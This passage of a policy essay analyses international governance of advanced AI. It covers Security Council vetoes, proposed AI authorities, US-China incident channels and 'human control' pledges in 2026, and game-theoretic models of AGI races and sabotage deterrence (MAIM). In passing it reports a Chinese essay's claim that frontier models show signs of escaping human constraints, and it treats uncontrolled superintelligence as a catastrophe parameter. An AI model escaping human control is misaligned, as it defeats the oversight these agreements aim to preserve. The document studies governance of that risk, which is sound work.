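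Stevens distinguishes deterrence based on interests, which works by threatening penalties, from deterrence based on norms, which makes certain acts widely unacceptable. The best-known example of a deterrent norm is the nuclear taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whether or not the enemy can retaliate. He thought a similar taboo on cyberattacks was unlikely. Nobody had a firm idea of what a cyberwar would look like, so there was little public pressure to avoid one, and states were building up their cyber capabilities.

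He expected agreed norms to restrain some states, but to restrain "rogue" states, criminals and terrorists only if backed by coordinated and credible force. This supports Taddeo's demand for enforcement but not her choice of enforcer. Stevens also reports that in 2008 an American expert commission judged the UN politically incapable of enforcing a cybersecurity treaty. The commission wanted the United States to gather like-minded countries around a set of norms and to punish states that refused to follow them.

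### The veto

The commission's doubt points to a problem that Taddeo doesn't mention in either article. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto those measures against itself.

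Taddeo's own examples include Russian attacks on Estonia and Georgia, Chinese and Russian intrusions into American government offices, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran, for which most experts blame the United States and Israel. At least one suspect in each of these cases has a veto, as do both of the countries that lead in AI.

Giving the investigation to a separate body would only partly help. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed panel that had blamed Syria's government for chemical attacks. Even a panel that no state could close would only be able to expose the culprit. If a veto were certain, the chance of formal punishment would be zero even if the investigation always identified the culprit, who would face only embarrassment and whatever penalties other states chose to impose by themselves.

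The Council could still act against states that have neither a veto nor a powerful protector. The United States and China might both want it to stop a small state or a terrorist group from acquiring dangerous AI. The Council is therefore better suited to limiting the spread of AI capabilities than to restraining the countries with the most advanced ones.

Governments have considered removing the veto in a similar case. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and its delegate, Bernard Baruch, insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which did not trust American motives, rejected the plan. A state asked to give up its veto today would face much the same difficulty, because it would have to trust the other members not to use the authority against it.

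### The conflict over attribution

Taddeo's form of deterrence works without attribution, but the enforcing authority she proposes depends on it. The two could work together if defenders retaliated against the attacking system within seconds and investigators later established who was responsible and whether the retaliation was lawful.

The norms would then have to specify when a state may strike a computer whose owner it does not know. If the computer belongs to an innocent hospital, the authority may have to name the defender as a violator. A strict rule would discourage the retaliation on which Taddeo's deterrence relies, while a lenient one would let an aggressor attack first and claim that it was responding. Taddeo asks for proportionate responses but does not say which of these risks to accept.

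One answer is to make attribution easier before anything goes wrong. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman suggests a global red line against AI systems that nobody can trace to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. A system might carry a digital signature in its code, much as an aircraft carries a transponder. Chesterman admits that sophisticated actors would find ways round such a rule. It would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because users can alter the copies they run.

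### What carries over to frontier AI

Taddeo's argument applies most directly to hacking with AI, which still involves an attack, a victim and a machine to trace. Building a frontier model, by contrast, may harm nobody for months, and policing it depends more on verifying compliance than on attributing attacks. The authority would also have to decide which models were dangerous before any of them had done damage. It would have to act before a developer published a model's parameters, because no sanction can recall the model after that.

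Her account of deterrence also assumes repeated rounds, in which a state that is attacked retaliates and so discourages the next attack. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that a single breach of an AI agreement might give the violator enough power to make retaliation impossible. If so, punishing a breach afterwards would not be enough, and an authority would have to stop the violator's project while it was under way.

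Taddeo's norms bind states, but companies build most AI systems. International law does not close this gap by itself. Chesterman explains that a state is responsible for its own agencies and for contractors that exercise governmental authority, but usually not for what private companies do. The state must still take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries, and warn them if harm occurs. A government could meet that standard while a company on its territory races towards superintelligence.

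A treaty could make states pay for harm caused by their AI companies, even when no one was at fault. The 1972 Space Liability Convention does this for damage on the ground caused by objects launched from a state's territory. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their companies closely, and investigators would not have to prove negligence. But compensation helps only when the state can afford to repair the harm.

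The case against a private-led authority is stronger for AI than it was for cyberspace, because AI companies would be policing themselves. Chesterman gives the example of an outside advisory council on technology that Google set up in March 2019 and closed less than two weeks later, after criticism. Emery-Xu and colleagues think professional norms can restrain researchers when little money or power is at stake, but expect them to fail when breaking them could make a company enormously rich or shift the balance of power between states.

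### Designs for an international AI authority

Several proposals would fill the authority's role for AI, but they differ widely on who would decide on punishment. The table compares three of them with Taddeo's.

| Design | Main powers | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taddeo's authority for cyberspace | Ensures compliance, investigates, exposes and punishes | Security Council: nine of 15 votes and no veto | Sanctions or, in extreme cases, force |
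| Chesterman's International AI Agency | Sets safety standards, shares information on untraceable systems, coordinates emergency responses | A board of member states, with no voting rule specified | None of its own; relies on states and, in extreme cases, the Security Council |
| NPT+, from Emery-Xu and colleagues | No central body; major powers control exports and share benefits | Each major power for itself | Loss of access to technology, and pressure from major powers |
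| International compute organisation | Holds most frontier compute, develops AI and monitors its use | Larger majorities for heavier penalties; roughly 30% of members can use off-switches | Loss of access to models, then to compute; shutdown; as a last resort, attack |

Chesterman models his agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not using it to build weapons. His agency would similarly share the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits on it. Its two main red lines would be weapons that operate without meaningful human control and AI systems that pose a real risk of becoming uncontrollable. States would periodically review progress towards general AI and consider whether to restrict research further.

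The agency would have little power to make anyone obey. Chesterman sees this as necessary for broad membership, since fewer states adhere to stricter laws or join stronger institutions. But his design still has the veto problem, because the agency could report that an American or Chinese project had crossed a red line and the accused government could then block any action in the Security Council. Chesterman doubts that states will agree to much while AI has produced nothing comparable to Hiroshima, and fears that they may create the necessary institutions only after a first emergency.

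NPT+, which Emery-Xu and colleagues named after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), avoids the veto because it would not require the major powers to submit to anyone. A few states would keep the most advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. They would use export controls and other pressure to stop that AI from spreading, and compensate other countries with access to its benefits, for instance by letting them use models that run on the major powers' computers.

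The case for a modest non-proliferation agreement is historical. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers accepting verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers gave up biological weapons by treaty, but they could rely on nuclear weapons instead, and the treaty had no means of verification. A non-proliferation agreement requires less of the major powers because it preserves their lead.

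For the same reason, NPT+ would not stop a race between the major powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would be enough only if the dangers levelled off as AI improved, leaving those powers with little to gain from taking further risks. A major power may also ignore breaches by its friends. During the Cold War, the United States made non-proliferation a central aim of its foreign policy and offered protection to countries that complied. A regime like this for AI would need a similar commitment.

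*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

The most ambitious approach, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call an international monopoly, is to take frontier development out of national control. If only one body were allowed the means to train frontier models, inspectors would only need to find unauthorised chips, rather than judge what each state was doing with its own data centres. But one state or group of states might take over the body and use it against the rest.

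The compute organisation in the table is a monopoly with safeguards against such a takeover, borrowed from MAIM. It would gather most frontier compute in a few remote sites and respond to violations in steps, beginning with loss of access to the best models. Its members would also hold remote off-switches that work without the organisation's consent, and could shut down a project if about 30% of members agreed. As a last resort, states with the means could attack a site on their own.

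This reverses the Security Council's rule, under which a single state can block a punishment that the other 14 members want. In a compute organisation with 50 members, 15 could impose a shutdown that the other 35 opposed. No major power could protect its own project with a veto, but a minority could close a project that had broken no rule. Penalties that also fall on the innocent give everyone less reason to comply, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A higher threshold would reduce this risk but make it easier for allies to shield one another. The last resort is still an attack, so the design still carries the dangers of escalation that critics see in MAIM.

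Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a related idea, in which systems for training AI run only when several powers each supply a digital key. Withholding a key would act as a veto that stops the training run, whereas a Security Council veto stops a punishment and lets the violation continue. They think the United States and China would more readily accept each other's keys at an international facility than in their own data centres. This would work only if the keys were technically secure and neither country had enough compute elsewhere to do without the facility.

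Any of these stronger designs would require the leading country to give up part of its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that other states could offer enough in return once that lead was large. They also think limits that keep rivals level might leave several countries close to the same breakthrough, each tempted to cheat or neglect safety. But they expect states to accept verifiable limits most easily before any state has pulled far ahead or developed capabilities it wants to hide.

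## The case that only modest, non-binding agreements are within reach

The stronger designs for an AI authority would require the United States and China to accept inspectors, penalties or the loss of a veto. Some writers doubt that either country will agree. They expect most restraint to come from smaller steps, which governments can take alone, with allies or in talks with a rival. Dealings between the two countries in 2026 have so far followed this pattern.

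### The path of hostile cyber operations

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) predicts that states can reach only modest, non-binding agreements on the AI systems that governments use in national security decisions. Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council, rejects the comparison with nuclear arms control. She expects efforts to regulate AI to resemble those for hostile cyber operations, where states have struggled to agree on what is acceptable. She thinks a global agreement on AI will also be very difficult without an international crisis.

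She expects most norms to develop inside individual countries in the near term, with some discussion among close allies. Small groups of like-minded states would build their own systems in line with their values. They would use espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecution against adversaries to slow and contest what they see as misuse.

Her forecast therefore includes penalties, but each government decides when to impose them. This avoids the veto that would stop Taddeo's authority from acting. However, it also means that governments punish other states under standards those states have never accepted. The punished states can dismiss the penalties as political or respond with their own.

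Non-binding measures are also easier to adopt. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cites withdrawals from nuclear treaties and failed campaigns to ban lethal autonomous weapons as signs of how hard formal agreements have become. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, whereas a president can agree to a voluntary measure without Congress.

### Why a treaty on frontier development may fail

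Deeks focuses on how governments use AI. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers whether governments could limit the development of more capable systems. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he thinks a comprehensive treaty on development would be futile.

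Koonin's first reason is that nobody could verify a binding agreement. Making nuclear weapons takes large plants and special materials, which inspectors can visit and count. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a developer may need to order suspicious DNA or run large trials, and might vaccinate its own population before an attack. He thinks AI leaves no comparable trace. From outside, training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it in seconds.

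This is persuasive for models of that size, but the most capable ones need far more computing power. Their data centres are large enough to find, which is why supporters of MAIM think rivals could sabotage them. Inspectors might still struggle to learn what a data centre was doing without also learning its secrets. Koonin's example shows that a treaty could not control every capable model, but a treaty could perhaps still limit the largest training runs. The gain would be temporary if better methods later let smaller computers produce equally dangerous models.

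Koonin also expects states to break promises that require sacrifice. He cites climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris, which have fallen far short of their aims, and repeated violations of the bans on chemical and biological weapons. An AI agreement would be even harder to uphold, because a state that held back could lose military power as well as income. He argues that outsiders could see whether democracies were complying, but authoritarian states with secretive research programmes could cheat, so a treaty would restrain only their competitors.

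The climate comparison assumes that restraint is a sacrifice. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a selfish reason to hold back, as in the assurance game, if it could tell that its rival was holding back too. Much of Koonin's pessimism about compliance therefore depends on his pessimism about verification.

His remaining reason is domestic politics. Few countries lost much by doing without nuclear weapons, but limits on AI could delay better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and software developers would press governments to lift the limits. They would have less reason to if a treaty covered only the most capable new systems and left existing models in use, though the benefits of the next generation would still be a strong temptation.

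Koonin supports international agreements on a few narrow subjects: weapons that kill without real human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He suggests using the screening of synthetic DNA orders as a template, since it could prevent severe harm with little burden on legitimate users. At home, he would require frontier companies to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to examine, much as bank examiners do.

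He compares the international agreements to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty with inspectors, so he wants something much narrower than a general AI treaty but stronger than a voluntary promise. Some of the agreements he suggests would be hard to verify. DNA companies have physical orders to screen, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step.

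### What confidence-building measures can do

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, recommends judging the latest agreements between the United States and China as confidence-building measures. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. They are therefore very weak as arms control, but they might still make an accidental conflict less likely.

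Other proposals for AI include joint crisis exercises, shared incident reports and common methods of testing models. Supporters claim only modest benefits. The American think tank CNAS (2021) thought sharing information about military AI could reduce the risk of inadvertent war, but called such measures no panacea. CNAS (2026) still expected that talks with China would, at best, help keep AI from causing crises and allow leaders to stop a slide into conflict.

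Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used it to tell Moscow that aircraft leaving its carriers were going to help a damaged American ship.

In 1972 the superpowers also signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It required captains to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and officers from both navies met regularly to discuss violations. The agreement was formally binding but had no inspectors or penalties. It could work without them because neither navy wanted a collision.

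An AI incident may be harder to explain than a collision. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network without orders. Washington could call to say it was an accident, but Beijing might not believe it, because a real attacker would say the same thing. Washington would be more convincing if it also explained how to shut the agent out, because an attacker would not want to reveal that.

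Measures that provide information about a rival's intentions could also affect a race. In the assurance game described earlier, a modest increase in trust can change which choice is better. If a state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4.0 on average and racing is worth 4.2. At 70%, holding back is worth 4.5 and racing 4.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would remain the better choice however much the state trusted its rival.

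A hotline for accidents would probably add little to this kind of trust, because countries would use it to report what has gone wrong, not to disclose what they are building. Regular exchanges about how each country tests its most capable models might add more, if officials on both sides were candid.

### From human control of nuclear weapons to "joint guardrails"

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of the recent commitments on 16 November 2024, when they agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine, so the promise required little change. It also left both free to use AI to detect an attack or advise on a response. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research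 Institute considered the statement an important point of agreement, but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

In May 2026, during a state visit by Donald Trump, China and the United States planned a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. In September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington, American officials led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

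After the Washington summit, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was to take place by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not limit the dialogue to superintelligence.

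The announcement did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times describes more specific ideas that experts from the two countries had just published. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without a definition, the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.

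In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modeled on the U.S. and Chinese armed forces' consultations about safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told an American television channel that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Trump said the same day as Bessent that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would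 negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent's wording leaves room for disagreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile would violate the first version, but perhaps not the second. Human involvement could also mean little more than an officer approving a machine's recommendation under pressure. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

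China's account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for stronger coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The table compares the two governments' accounts.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
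|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI, September | A named dialogue, with the next exchange by November | The countries "can continue their dialogue" and jointly prevent misuse |
| AI incidents, September | A channel between the governments | Also announced a channel |
| Human control, November | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | Xi: AI always under human control |
| Safeguards, November | Trump: "joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination on safety |
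| Chips, November | Bessent: tighter limits | Absent from the official summary of the talks; ministries objected separately |

Governments often emphasise what suits them, so these differences do not show that either side misreported the meeting. But the two governments may have different dangers in mind. Lonergan notes that China also considers AI a risk to the security of the ruling party, so Chinese officials could understand "human control" more broadly than American officials do.

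None of the commitments in the table comes with inspections or penalties. The September measures appear in published statements, but the guardrails and the understanding on military AI have no known text. The leaders did put other promises in writing that week. They and Vladimir Putin agreed to a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The declaration also promised talks on nuclear risks.

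It is unclear whether the AI dialogue has formally met. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI there, which may count as the promised exchange, but accounts of the summit do not describe a working session of officials. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is operating. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

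### Competition during the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

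The chip rule was the only AI measure that week with legal force, and the United States adopted it alone. This is close to what Deeks predicted. The rule also weakens Koonin's claim that anyone can buy the necessary computing power. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to that computing power entirely.

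Bessent insisted that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with this competition. He may be right that rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents even if they disagree about chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. China has less reason than the United States to like that arrangement. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures.

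In Shenzhen, Trump also told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. The guardrails he announced the next day may be consistent with this, because he described them as between "the two of us". In September, however, he had been reluctant to accept any new guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead. He may prefer two-country promises partly because no third party can enforce them.

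Chinese statements sound more alarmed. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

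The essay is evidence that Chinese leaders may take the danger seriously, which matters if the race is an assurance game. But a country that is behind also benefits when the country ahead accepts limits, so China could say the same things out of concern for safety or to gain an advantage. China would give better evidence by offering to disclose something it has reason to keep secret, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests on its own models.

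### Voluntary efforts beyond the two powers

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military AI. The panel reviews evidence about AI's opportunities and risks each year but does not tell governments what to do. Member states discuss its findings and share experience in the Dialogue, which the Assembly planned to hold in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

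The panel could give countries a common account of what AI systems can do, which might help them agree on what counts as a dangerous incident. Koonin's climate example is a reason for modest hopes, because governments have received shared scientific assessments since 1990 and have still missed many of their targets.

Britain has proposed another set of principles. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks would go further than anything the United States and China have announced, but Britain has not yet secured an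 agreement.

### When a rival stops answering

Critics argue that voluntary measures lapse when countries most need them. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Within three days China had cancelled talks between senior military commanders, annual defence policy talks and the consultations on safety at sea. It also held large military exercises around the island, which made an accident more likely.

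The maritime consultations between China and the United States, which Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model for AI, have themselves been interrupted. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two presidents agreed to restore military communication only in November 2023, and the maritime consultations resumed the following April.

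The episode shows that China is willing to close channels between the two countries as a penalty, in this case to express anger over Taiwan. It could easily do the same to the AI channel, which it could suspend without losing any trade. A dispute over chips could give Beijing a reason to do so, even if both governments still wanted to avoid AI accidents.

A binding treaty might not have survived either. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023. But treaties often require notice before a party withdraws, three months for the NPT, which gives others some time to respond, while a government can abandon a voluntary channel without notice.

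Some who want stronger rules would still begin with such channels. *Beyond the shadow war*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, calls for an enforceable system led by the United States and China, but its first steps include joint technical standards and hotlines for false alarms. It gives the example of an automated military surveillance system that mistook a Chinese container ship for a secret carrier of nuclear materials. A quick call could help clear up such an error without requiring either country to accept inspections.

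The AI channel could be made more durable by giving the routine work to technical staff, with agreed contacts, regular tests and a short list of incidents that each side must report. Officials could then use it without first asking their leaders whether relations were good enough. China's political leaders could still order them to stop, as they did with the maritime talks, but both sides would lose something by closing a channel they used regularly.

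## Do threats hold when the winner may take everything?

Incident channels may help two governments avoid an accident, but they are less useful to a government that believes its rival is about to win permanent dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues had this case in mind when they proposed MAIM. Whether threats would restrain states in that position depends partly on how the fear of catastrophe affects them. Two recent game-theoretic models give nearly opposite results.

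### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear stand-off. Its first version appeared in December 2025.

In the nuclear case, a state is considering a first strike. The strike disarms the enemy with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and the attacker loses D. Attacking costs I either way, while waiting preserves the peace and is worth zero. The state gains by attacking only if the prize exceeds

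V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose that I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.1. The expected loss from retaliation is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the prize must exceed (1 + 90) / 0.1 = 910, about nine times the damage from the war. A more destructive war raises the threshold further, which is how mutual assured destruction deters an attack. A new technology could weaken this deterrence. If it raised the chance of a successful disarming strike to 90%, the threshold would fall to about 12.

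Tan redefines two symbols for the AI race. V is the value of AGI, and π is the chance that the first AGI stays under control. π rises with the time spent on safety research. If control fails, both states lose D. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower receives a share S of the benefits.

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds

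V* = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

If the winner takes everything, S is zero and the threshold is 1 / 0.1 = 10, whether D is 100 or a million. Suppose AGI is worth 100 and D is 100. The leader can expect 10 − 90 − 1 = −81, and the follower −90, so deploying is slightly better than letting the rival deploy. If the alternative were that nobody deployed, deploying would be worthwhile only if AGI were worth more than 910. Tan calls the range between 10 and 910 the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. A larger catastrophe widens the region by raising its upper end.

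The restraint that nuclear powers show each other disappears in a winner-take-all AI race because waiting no longer protects anyone. The loser has no second strike to punish a leader that succeeds, and it shares the disaster if the leader fails.

A government that considers itself more careful than its rival has even less reason to wait. Suppose it puts its own chance of keeping control at 11% and its rival's at 10%. With D = 100, that one-point difference is worth 1, which covers the cost of deploying, so the government would go ahead for almost any prize. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in similar terms. He also doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race by itself. It might convince governments that D is larger, but that would affect the choice only for those that consider themselves more careful, and it would give them more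 reason to hurry.

### What the rival does if a state waits

This result depends largely on the assumption that if a state waits, its rival is certain to deploy an AGI, whereas in the nuclear calculation a state that waits gets peace. If the rival would deploy only with probability q, the threshold in a winner-takes-all race becomes (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π, which again depends on the size of the catastrophe.

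| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits | Prize needed to justify deploying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 50% | 460 |
| 0% | 910 |

Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. In Abraham and colleagues' model, states can still choose whether to accelerate, and a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable.

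The states in Tan's model can only deploy or wait, so the model does not test MAIM directly, but sabotage can be added to the same calculation. Suppose a state is sure that its rival will deploy. If it fears that the rival would stop nine in ten of its launches, its threshold rises from 10 to 100. If it is instead confident that it could stop nine in ten of the rival's launches, its threshold rises to 820. Confidence that it can stop its rival therefore restrains a state more than fear of being stopped, at least if sabotage is cheap and does not start a war. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' wish to keep data centres vulnerable, since a state that loses the ability to stop its rival has a reason to hurry.

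Tan proposes remedies that change the payoffs, including a penalty that falls only on the state or company that deploys. A regulator would hold a large deposit and keep it if the developer launched without independent safety certification. To make the leader account for both sides' losses, the penalty would have to be 2D, or 200 in this example, which would raise the threshold to 1,810. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

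The other remedy is to share the prize. Giving the follower a quarter of it raises the threshold only from 10 to 20, and reaching 1,810 would take a share of almost exactly half. Sharing would also be hard to enforce, because a winner strong enough to take the whole prize could refuse to share it. Both remedies would need an authority that had power over the leader before the race ended.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

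Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because, in their model, pausing can prevent the catastrophe. Two states each choose to race or pause, and the outcome depends on five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The leading state's advantage in capability | Varies |
| W | How much better winning is than losing safely | 1 (the loser gets nothing) |
| C | Harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | The unknown |
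| σ | Uncertainty about the technology; when it is high, an advantage in capability or speed counts for less | 0.1 |
| s | Chance that the winner's system is safe | 0.85 after racing, 1 after pausing |

Let p be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 here and measures the speed gained by racing. A state does better to pause

- when its rival pauses, if C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))p / (1 − s) − 1;
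- when its rival races, if C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)p / (1 − s) − 1.

For evenly matched states, p is 0.5, which gives the thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 mentioned earlier. They are far apart because pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe much more when the rival also pauses. If the rival is pausing, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% and the risk of catastrophe from zero to 12%. If the rival is racing, pausing cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 18% and lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%.

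A lead changes the thresholds, as the formulas show when the states are unequal.

| Leading state's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Mutual pause is stable once C reaches | Mutual pause is the only stable outcome once C reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The middle column rises because the weaker state is more tempted to cheat, and the last column falls because a leader with a comfortable advantage can risk stopping first. At 95%, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the weaker state keeps racing until C reaches 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

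These thresholds suggest how much a pause depends on threats. Where a pause is the only stable outcome, neither state needs threatening. Between the two thresholds, each needs evidence that the other will stop. Below the lower one, somebody must penalize racing, but the penalty need not be ruinous. If evenly matched states considered loss of control only as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 1), an expected penalty worth 7% of such a victory would remove the temptation to break a mutual pause. For governments that saw no danger at all, the penalty would have to be about a fifth. That is far less than Tan's 2D, although a fifth of the value of world dominance may still be more than ordinary sanctions could take away.

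At least one of the model's assumptions favors a moratorium. The model treats a pause as a period of safety work after which one state still builds superintelligence, and it assumes that a state that has paused then succeeds with no risk of catastrophe. A pause that left some risk would be worth less. The results are also very sensitive to σ, which nobody can measure. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 8.9 to about 2.2.

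Roussel and colleagues think governments are starting to rate C more highly. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that leaders rate catastrophe at several times the value of victory. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

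In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that danger can favour restraint. Root analyses several games about the race to AGI and adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

### Would a nuclear power carry out the threat?

A payoff table can include sabotage without showing that any government would order it against a nuclear-armed rival. Delaney, in his essay for IAPS, assumes that the United States is ahead and reduces MAIM to three claims, each with a rough probability:

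1. China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply a 58% chance that China never mounts an effective attack, and a 17% chance that it mounts one but the United States refuses to back down. Of the three outcomes, refusal gives both sides the most reason to escalate, though it need not lead to war, since the United States might move its work to protected sites.

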